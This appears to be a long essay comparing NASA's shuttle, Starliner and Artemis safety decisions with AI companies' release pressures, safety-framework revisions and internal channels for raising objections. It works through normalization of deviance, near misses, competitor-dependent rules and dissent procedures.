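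NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam. It had counted only the flights since the previous loss it knew of, and had included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose any. The board went through all the pictures and found seven losses from the left ramp, counting Columbia's last flight, in 72 flights with usable images. That is a rate of about 10%. At this rate, the chance of at least one loss in the two flights that NASA had decided to make before getting an answer was

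$$1-0.9^2=0.19,$$

or nearly one in five.

The people at the review discussed whether foam was an accepted risk or not a safety issue, settled on "accepted risk", and signed the certificate. Linda Ham, who attended and later chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, privately called the argument "lousy" while Columbia was in orbit. The papers for Columbia's own readiness review did not mention the foam loss on STS-112. The rules didn't require it, because managers had not recorded the loss as an anomaly.

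A waiver is signed and leaves the requirement in place. When foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank, NASA mostly changed what it called the problem, which is harder to notice afterwards than a waiver.

### Did the managers know they were gambling?

Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions about the O-rings to Russian roulette, because each safe flight encouraged managers to lower their standards a little more. Many people concluded that the managers knew the danger and took a chance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first held much the same view. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she said that, based on the commission's report, NASA seemed to have had "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the risks. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this theory the amoral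 calculator model, in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose by it.

Vaughan changed her mind after years in the archives. NASA's rules allowed waivers and set out how to get one, although a waiver looks like rule-breaking to an outsider. In her account, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* summarises, nobody was gambling with the crew's lives. She called the process she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers officially record a sign of danger, study it and conclude that the risk is acceptable, and the shuttle flies. The next time, they compare the damage with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. Each step can be small and well documented, so nobody notices how far the standard has moved since 1977.

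The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted this explanation and compared NASA's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each new problem. It also objected to Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may be fatal. NASA's managers looked at one launch at a time, and several harmless flights usually followed each bad one. They also grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over faults they did consider dangerous, such as damaged wiring.

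The documents mostly support Vaughan. In August 1985, Mulloy's office and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and argued that it was safe to keep flying, which they would be unlikely to do if they were hiding a gamble. But her explanation fits some decisions less well than others. Russell knew a problem was unsolved but recommended closing it because someone asked him to, and by then some of Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted the risk. Feynman's criticism also holds even if the managers were sincere, because inferring that a design is safe from a safe flight is just as bad when people believe it.

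The explanations call for different remedies. Punishment may deter people who knowingly take forbidden risks, but it won't do much to stop people who believe they are following the rules. Those who believe they are complying need someone outside the project to keep comparing the hardware with the original requirement. The board still held individuals responsible for their actions, but it didn't think NASA could solve the problem by replacing them.

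### Near misses

Experiments suggest that people learn the wrong lesson when chance helps to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, call these events near misses and argue that managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a serious fault that did no harm only because of the way the spacecraft happened to be facing. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and asked them to make a risky choice. The group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses was more willing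 to take the risk, although the paragraph didn't make the danger any smaller.

The experiments show that the effect can occur without a deadline or a boss. They can't show how strong it was at NASA, because the participants were making a choice on a screen, with nobody's life at stake.

Feeling a little safer after a harmless event can be reasonable. Suppose that before any foam came off the ramp, an engineer thought it equally likely that such a loss was harmless or that it had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle. Six losses then do no serious damage, as happened before Columbia. If the foam is dangerous, the chance of six harmless losses is $0.9^6\approx0.53$. The engineer should now put the probability that foam is dangerous at

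$$\frac{0.5\times0.53}{0.5\times0.53+0.5\times1}\approx0.35.$$

The estimated chance that the next foam loss destroys the shuttle falls from 5% to about 3.5%. That is some reassurance, but far too little to justify calling foam a maintenance problem. The calculation also includes only whether the shuttle survived. The O-ring that lost 0.171 inches came from a successful flight too, and anyone who looked at the ring's condition instead of the flight's outcome should have become more worried.

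### Artemis II's heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision over the heat shield for Artemis II. The Orion capsule's shield is supposed to char and wear away gradually during the return to Earth, but on Artemis I it cracked and lost pieces. NASA had already built the next one from the same material, and replacing it would have meant a long delay.

After about two years of investigation, NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the heat shield material because it could not escape fast enough. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen, and come down again, and the buildup happened between the two periods of strongest heating. NASA planned a different return for Artemis II to reduce the buildup. It also noted that the Artemis I cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and it tested whether the structure under the shield would survive if large pieces came off.

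The best-known objector was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-protection specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. He argued that NASA could not reliably predict how the cracks would form and grow, so it could not know that the new path would keep them small. He thought NASA had reasoned the same way before both shuttle accidents.

The case resembles the foam in that NASA again flew with a fault its designers hadn't intended and justified this by calculating how much damage the vehicle could take. But this time NASA did not fly again until it had an explanation, whereas with the foam it flew twice more while still waiting to hear the cause. It also changed the flight because of what it found and chose a different material for later shields. The head of the agency heard the critics in person before he approved the plan.

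The astronauts returned safely in April 2026, but we can't tell from that who was right, because a safe return was likely either way. Even if the chance of losing the crew had been 1 in 20, which NASA would surely have found unacceptable, the astronauts would still have had a 95% chance of coming home.

### Deadlines

In late 2002, NASA's managers also had a date to meet. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, which would require ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date.

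The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that NASA's schedule was realistic when NASA approved it, and did not object to ambitious schedules in general. But delays used up the spare time, and managers responded by cutting back some tests, planning for staff to work through the holidays, and arranging to hire a third shift. By December 2002 they expected to be one or two months late but still had not moved the target date.

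Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure. Many of the staff disagreed, and the board thought the evidence supported them. One worker suspected that the schedule influenced people subconsciously: "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does." This could easily have happened with the foam. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the station's crew would have stayed in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Requesting a report in December avoided the delay that treating the foam as an in-flight anomaly might have caused.

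AI companies set their own launch dates, but they face competition. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not skipped any tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine an OpenAI model now had days, which OpenAI attributed partly to automation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

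OpenAI has changed a good deal since then. In August 2026 it paused some of its work on Astra, and it now requires a safety review before staff use a new model. But the pressure remains. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A few days before the pause, Anthropic had said that its models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company.

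### Rules that depend on competitors

NASA relaxed its standards by comparing each flight with earlier ones. An AI company can also compare itself with its rivals, and some frontier safety frameworks explicitly allow this.

When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, saw this as the beginning of a race to the bottom.

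OpenAI argues that strict limits on its own model prevent little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. This may sometimes be true, but a promise to keep stronger safeguards than the worst company is weak if that company's safeguards keep getting worse. OpenAI itself also decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

Anthropic deals with competitors in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which makes some of its promises depend on what other companies do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up AI research:

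- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
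- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two promises would be demanding if they applied, but neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably when they would be needed most. Anthropic has clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and says it would strongly consider doing so in other situations, but it hasn't promised to.

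The policy also lets a company argue from marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either of two companies' models alone would create a 4% chance of a catastrophe, and that both together would create a 5% chance, because most attackers would use whichever model they could get. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only one percentage point. If both accept this argument, the public faces a 5% risk that neither company feels responsible for. The same problem arises whenever the dangers from different models overlap.

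Anthropic has adopted some protections against misusing the argument. It must acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. When the argument contributes to a decision to proceed despite a high risk across the industry, the company must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what good it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also needs approval from its board and the trust when the argument plays a major role. These requirements make it much harder to relax a standard unnoticed, but two companies could still relax their standards in response to each other.

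### When a company changes its rules near a release

AI companies usually change a rule rather than announce that they are waiving it for a particular model. Sometimes they should, since they wrote the early frameworks before anyone had much experience with the dangers. But a company will publish much the same explanation whether it has learned that the rule was bad or just finds it inconvenient.

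| Change | If the company was learning | If the standard was eroding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic extends the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. | Rushed tests can miss what a model is able to do. | Anthropic had just missed the old deadline by three days. |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one. | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. | The promise would have settled the next standard before there was a model that had to meet it. |
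| April 2025: OpenAI stops testing models for mass persuasion before release. | Persuasion is hard to measure in advance, and usage rules may work better. | OpenAI dropped a risk from its framework as models were getting more persuasive. |
| May 2025: Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard. | For weapons, the main danger is many people tricking the model, not an employee stealing it. | Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. |
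| February 2026: Anthropic replaces most fixed safeguards for future models with risk reports. | Nobody knows yet which safeguards future models will need. | Two weeks earlier it had said that its latest model was getting hard to clear under the old rules. |
| August 2026: OpenAI starts rewriting its framework while it prepares Astra for release. | Much of the old text was written when the dangers were theoretical. | It had to decide what a Critical model required while it wanted to release one. |

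Neither column is obviously right about every change. OpenAI tightened its security while it was rewriting its framework, so the last change looks more like learning than the timing suggests. The case for the longer testing interval is also fairly good. Anthropic itself reported missing the deadline and said the three extra days had produced better tests. A three-day delay doesn't explain why the interval had to double, but Anthropic also kept a separate requirement to run new tests when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold.

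The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic's reasoning about employees may well be correct, but nothing in it was new that month. The company had revised the same policy six weeks earlier and kept the stricter wording. It seems to have examined the requirement closely only when it would soon have to meet it. People often first examine a rule carefully when it gets in their way. They may then find a real mistake, but they are much less likely to look for mistakes that make the rule too lenient.

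It is therefore useful to check whether a company's revisions ever make a release harder, as some of Anthropic's do. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. It also helps to ask whether the new argument would have persuaded anyone before the model existed. A company could make this easier to judge by applying a relaxed rule only from the next model onwards. People who want to launch the current model would then gain nothing by proposing the change, and if it is a real improvement, waiting one release usually does little harm.

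## How an objection travels inside an organisation

An objection can change a decision only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. While Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers tried several times to get photographs of its damaged wing, but each attempt failed within NASA's management. NASA has since created a formal procedure for dissent, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own reporting channels.

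### The requests for photographs

Columbia took off on 16 January. The next day, NASA's photo analysts saw on film that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing about 82 seconds into the flight, but no camera had a clear enough view to show the damage. The Defense Department had satellites and telescopes that might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for such pictures and eight other missed opportunities to learn more about the damage.

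| Date | Who asked | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, then a launch manager at Kennedy | Hale telephoned a Defense Department contact on 22 January, but Linda Ham had the request cancelled. |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager at Johnson | Austin also contacted the Defense Department, and Ham's cancellation ended this request too. |
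| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, emailed Paul Shack, a manager in his own department | Shack told him that the shuttle's managers were not asking for outside help. |
| 22 January | Mike Card, of the headquarters safety office, raised it with safety staff at Johnson and with his own boss | Nobody acted. |
| 23 January | Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, asked the flight director LeRoy Cain | Cain checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue". |
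| 29 January | Card raised it with William Readdy, the head of space flight | Readdy would accept pictures only if taking them did not interfere with other work. Nobody took any. |

Rocha co-led the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers who were estimating the damage. The team agreed on 21 January that its estimates would stay very uncertain without better pictures. Rocha wrote to Shack, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent the request up through engineering management, not to the people running the mission. The board thought this made the pictures seem like something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

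Ham chaired the Mission Management Team. When she heard people were talking to the Defense Department, she asked colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures. Nobody she asked had one, so she stopped the request without asking the Debris Assessment Team. She had already told a meeting that there wasn't much anyone could do about the foam during the flight, and some managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough to help.

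The engineers learned that their request had been refused, but not why. They came to believe they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They couldn't do this without knowing how bad the damage was, which was what they wanted the pictures to show. The burden of proof had moved to the engineers, as it had on the night before Challenger's launch.

On 22 January, Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he did not want to bypass the chain of command, and that after raising the matter with Shack he would defer to management's judgement.

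Having several routes for a request helps less when they all end with the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request has to pass through five people and each passes it on 80% of the time. Its chance of getting through is $0.8^5\approx0.33$. With three separate routes, the chance that at least one request gets through is $1-0.67^3\approx0.70$. But if all three routes end with the same manager, who would refuse four requests out of five, the chance of success can't be higher than 20% however many people ask. On Columbia, the two requests that got as far as the Defense Department both ended with Ham.

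### What happened to the uncertainty

The Debris Assessment Team presented its analysis on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. The team had used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam would cut into the shuttle's heat tiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team thought this was too pessimistic, partly because Crater did not account for the tiles' denser bottom layer.

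They were also using Crater far outside its tested range. One of their slides, prepared by Boeing, was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggests that the real damage would be less than predicted. Near the bottom, the slide gave the volume of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches and that of the foam ramp as 1,920, which is 640 times as large. Tufte, who had criticised the Challenger charts, also criticised this slide, and the board reprinted his analysis.

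McCormack then summarised the work for the Mission Management Team without showing the slides. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, but added that nobody had found a danger to the flight so far. Ham restated this to the others as no danger to the flight and "nothing that we're going to do different". The engineers had based their conclusion on guesses about the impact, which a photograph could have checked. Ham's version left out those guesses, although nobody had lied or suppressed anything.

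Photographs might have saved the crew. The board asked NASA what it could have done had it discovered the hole early in the flight. NASA found that it might have been able to launch the shuttle Atlantis to fetch the astronauts before about 15 February, when Columbia would have run out of the chemical that cleaned its air. The rescue would have been dangerous and hurried, but the managers never had to consider it.

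### NASA's formal dissent

NASA now has a procedure for someone in Rocha's position. It called this a Dissenting Opinion until 2020 and now calls it Formal Dissent. As Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain to staff at NASA's Goddard centre, it is for a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone believes is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review. It works roughly like this:

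1. Any person or organisation, however junior, can start it after a decision. They notify a technical authority for engineering, safety or health.
2. The technical authority tries to settle the matter within the project and warns the project manager that a formal dissent may be coming.
3. The two sides agree on a description of the dispute. Each explains how it sees the risks and effects of the decision, and they identify exactly where they disagree.
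4. A manager decides. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the head of NASA.
5. The technical authority makes sure that someone documents the dissent and its outcome.

In an earlier version of the procedure, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the two sides can write the joint statement as a memo that defines the issue and identifies the facts they both accept. A representative of each view approves the memo. It then goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* point out that writing the memo may resolve the dispute, and that if it doesn't, the next manager can decide more efficiently.

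This memo would have helped with Columbia. Ham would have had to agree on its text with the engineers she never consulted, and it would have been hard to write without mentioning that the engineers lacked pictures. The extra notification also matters, because a manager can't quietly settle a dispute the boss already knows about. Before Challenger's launch, Reinartz and Mulloy could keep the engineers' objection at Level III because nobody had to tell Aldrich.

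Appeals can take a long time. Goddard's engineering line has eight levels, from a project's lead systems engineer to the head of NASA, although the centre's director can send a dispute to headquarters by a faster route. Hyde and colleagues call the review "timely" but give no limit in days. Columbia had ten days left when Rocha drafted his email, so a dissenter appealing through all eight levels during the flight would have needed an answer from each within about a day.

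The procedure also requires dissenters to bring a well-supported argument based on data. This is reasonable for most engineering disputes, since a manager can't do much with a vague feeling. But the Debris Assessment Team was asking for data. When a manager turns down a request for a test or a photograph, the dissenter should only have to show that the result could change the decision and that getting it would take few resources compared with the possible loss.

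Hyde and colleagues warn that project managers also face "churn", when people keep arguing after a decision without filing a formal dissent, or threaten to file one to delay the work. A formal procedure protects managers from this because it ends in a decision that everyone can refer to. It gives the dissenter a hearing but not a veto. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety, for example, were overruled when they objected to the STS-121 launch in 2006.

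### Differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has a more independent procedure called the differing professional opinion programme. Under its Management Directive 10.159, an employee who disagrees with an established agency position describes the position, explains the disagreement, and assesses what could happen if the agency keeps the position. A panel of three examines the case, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. The panel reports to the director of the office concerned, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome, and employees can ask it to release the full record.

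A dissenter at NASA argues the case to a series of managers, each of whom may have worked with the person who made the decision. The commission instead uses a panel whose members took no part in the decision, and the dissenter may trust one of them. But the panel only advises, so the director can still reject its findings.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions is also slow. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in July 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant should not run until the commission had dealt with it properly. The commission rejected his argument the following May and his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout, which may have been the right decision, but a procedure that takes more than a year would be useless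 for an AI release planned for the following week.

The commission has a quicker procedure called non-concurrence for decisions that aren't final yet. An employee who has to sign off on a document can refuse and attach their reasons, and the manager must respond before issuing the document. This fits a model release better, because the person who makes the final decision sees the objection and the reply together.

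### Did Starliner's engineers get a hearing?

NASA's crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner tested these reforms in 2024. Starliner launched on 5 June with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a while it could not move forward. The crew recovered four of them and docked. NASA then spent eleven weeks deciding whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner.

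In public, NASA's managers described a healthy debate. Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, spoke of "combating organizational silence" and accepted that hearing everyone out would slow things down. On 24 August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* reported that Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, called the discussions tense but denied they were heated. NASA said the decision was unanimous.

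The investigators heard a different story in 66 interviews. People remembered yelling, and one described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Managers published no agenda for the mission management team's meetings, so people went to every meeting in case the team decided about the crew at that one. Some NASA staff felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe.

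Technical authorities were among those who felt that managers ignored or undervalued their advice. This is especially worrying because they are responsible for guiding other people's dissents. NASA needed "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision, according to the part of the report quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026). Some people stopped speaking up because leaders seemed to have already made up their minds. One asked why anyone should bother when the person in charge was "driving in one direction". Roberto had studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, and he saw the same pattern in the Starliner case.

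Formal Dissent couldn't do much about this, because the procedure begins only once there is a decision, and managers can push a team towards an answer for weeks before they formally decide anything. When reporters asked in August about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from, which was probably true.

The objectors still got further than Rocha did. NASA ran thruster tests on the ground, kept the astronauts on the station, and sent the capsule home without them. This was partly because the astronauts were safe on the station and could return on a SpaceX capsule, which made the warning much easier to heed. Ham, by contrast, thought there was nothing she could do about a damaged wing.

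Starliner landed safely, but one of the crew capsule's thrusters failed on the way down. If its only remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died. Members of NASA's outside safety panel thought that classifying the earlier thruster failures as a mishap or a close call right after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide about the crew's return. Boeing still has redesign work to do, and NASA does not expect to put astronauts on Starliner again before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

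### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic has a procedure for employees who think the company has broken its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the February 2026 version, an employee has to make a formal report, by email or through an anonymous hotline, to start an investigation. Talking to someone informally is not enough. By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer investigates the report.

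The officer also approves releases and interprets the policy, so a report may well concern one of the officer's own decisions. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer.

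Employees can therefore report to someone else. Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to offer as a recipient at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is an improvement on having a single recipient, although a board member can also be an executive. In 2025, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who was on the board and is the chief executive's sister.

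Anthropic must investigate reports promptly, fix any problem it confirms, and record both the report and the findings. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. The board also gets a quarterly update on both confirmed and unconfirmed reports, which makes it harder for an investigator to hide a complaint from the board by rejecting it.

All of this applies only to breaches of the policy. Suppose an employee thinks a model shouldn't be released because it behaves strangely on long tasks, but Anthropic has run its tests, the officer has approved the release, and nobody has broken a rule. The employee may be right, but the investigator has no breach to investigate. Similarly, Mulloy didn't pass the O-ring objection up, partly because no launch commit criterion had been broken.

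The employee can also use a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, or an emergency system for incidents in which people may be misusing Anthropic's services (Anthropic, 2026). Employees can comment on draft risk reports, and the board and the trust receive those comments, but Anthropic can release a model between reports. For objections to a single release, Anthropic has published no equivalent of Formal Dissent, in which a named person must answer the objection and the employee can appeal.

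### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure covers more kinds of objection. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, new risks from a model's abilities, and gaps in the launch process. An employee who thinks a release is unwise can therefore use the procedure even if nobody has broken a rule.

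OpenAI prefers employees to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or they may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

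The review is meant to check whether the right people are deciding and have enough information. This sensible test would have caught the failure before Challenger's launch, when Aldrich and Moore didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. It helps less when the leadership has heard an employee's argument and rejected it. The policy asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and advises them that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

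OpenAI does not treat the review as a formal investigation, and it gives no deadlines for safety concerns. But it aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. Intentional violations of its AI safety policies count as misconduct, so an employee who can identify a deliberate breach is likely to get a faster and more formal answer than one who thinks the policy itself is too weak.

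*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. It still found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee, and no promise to report on how well the system works. It also found Compliance's independence from the company's lawyers and executives unclear.

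| | What someone can object to | Who considers it | Right of appeal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Formal Dissent | Any important decision | Successive levels of management | Yes, up to the head of NASA | "Timely" |
| Differing professional opinion | An established position of the nuclear regulator | A panel of three advises, and the office director decides | Yes, to the top staff official | Target times, but Peck's case took over a year |
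| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | A breach of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an alternative | None stated in the policy | "Promptly" |
| OpenAI's AI safety concerns | Any risk of harm from its technology | Compliance and subject experts | None stated | None stated |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI give outsiders much less to compare. AIWI found in December 2025 that they had published their reporting policies only in fragments or not at all, and it still listed the policies as unpublished in January 2026. The companies may have good internal systems, but prospective employees can't check, and neither can anyone else who might be harmed if a warning is ignored.

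### Why people keep quiet

A good channel for objections only helps if people use it. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. They most often worried about being seen as a troublemaker or damaging a relationship, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample is far too small to show how common silence is at AI companies, but similar reasons came up at NASA.

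Fear of punishment only partly explains why employees stay silent. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that employees hold unspoken rules about speaking up, which they may have learned long before they met their current boss. Two of these rules are that you shouldn't go over your boss's head and that you need solid data before you raise a problem. Rocha's reasons for not sending his email closely fit the first rule, and the Debris Assessment Team was held back by the second. Even a manager who is willing to listen may therefore not hear about problems. In its posters, NASA told people to speak up, but not that it was acceptable for an engineer to bypass a manager who had already refused.

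A company can try to avoid this problem by assigning someone to object, as OpenAI does when it requires a dissent report on the safety case for a training run. The assigned critic doesn't have to be brave, and colleagues can't hold the criticism against someone who was told to make it. Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments on devil's advocates and found that people made better decisions with one than with only an expert's recommendation.

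Real disagreement seems to work better still. In an experiment described in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people thought of more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone assigned to disagree. This was true even when people knew that the devil's advocate held the opinion anyway. Perhaps listeners can dismiss a performance more easily than a colleague's sincere belief, and a person playing a role may give up sooner.

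The participants were solving a problem in a laboratory, with no career at stake, and Nemeth's team measured their ideas rather than the outcome of a real decision. The results therefore don't show that assigned critics are useless. But a company that has one shouldn't assume it has heard from the people who actually object. It could ask the critic to find those people and include their arguments, anonymously if they prefer.

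### Do hotlines help?

The best large study of internal reporting suggests that companies should welcome complaints. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports from US public companies that used the hotline provider NAVEX. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines. Stubben and Welch wrote in Harvard Business Review that a company whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

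This doesn't show that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may get more reports because their employees trust them, and they might be sued less anyway. Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment, theft or accounting, where an investigator can find out whether someone broke a rule, whereas people may agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous to release. Still, the result is useful for a board that gets quarterly updates, as Anthropic's does. If there are no reports, the directors should ask whether employees trust the hotline before concluding that all is well.

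Employees also have to consider what may happen to them. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to which 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, but so had 95% of those who suffered retaliation. If both figures described the same group of people, the ratio between the retaliation rates for those who had reported internally and those who hadn't would be

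$$\frac{0.95/0.75}{0.05/0.25}\approx 6.3.$$

The figures don't describe the same group, so the true ratio could be quite different. Internal reporters would also suffer more retaliation even if managers treated every known whistleblower alike, because a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about. But the figures are a good reason for employees to find out what legal protection they have before they report anything serious, and AIWI advises them to consult an independent lawyer first.

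Anonymity helps less on a small team. If only four people have seen a test result, a manager can often guess who complained about it, even if the complaint came through OpenAI's hotline, which hides a reporter's identity from the company's systems. A named objection also has the advantage that the decision-maker can ask questions and get quick answers. Uber's executives knew whom to ask about the warning they received days before the crash in Tempe, because Robbie Miller had put his name to the email.

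## When the decider disagrees

The person who decides may listen carefully to an objection and still reject it. Before the shuttle mission STS-121 in July 2006, for example, NASA's administrator overruled both his chief engineer and his head of safety.

### The foam ramps on STS-121

STS-121 was the second mission after the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off the fuel tank but missed the shuttle. "We were lucky," Hale, the shuttle programme manager, said in *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says*. NASA removed the long ramps that had shed the piece but left 37 smaller ones, called ice-frost ramps. These covered the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank, and engineers had found that the ramps' thick foam could crack underneath and come loose.

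NASA tried a new design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel. Spaceflight Now reported that the old design lost only a little foam under similar conditions, so managers decided to fly the old one until they had something better.

The heaviest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, according to Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006). Computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, which could do catastrophic damage if they came off at the worst time and place. NASA's engineers therefore classed the danger as "probable/catastrophic". Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, explained in Harwood's *Griffin again defends launch decision on eve of liftoff* (2006) that this meant a 50-50 chance of a catastrophe in 100 flights. NASA had never before cleared a shuttle to fly with a system that it formally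 rated an unacceptable risk.

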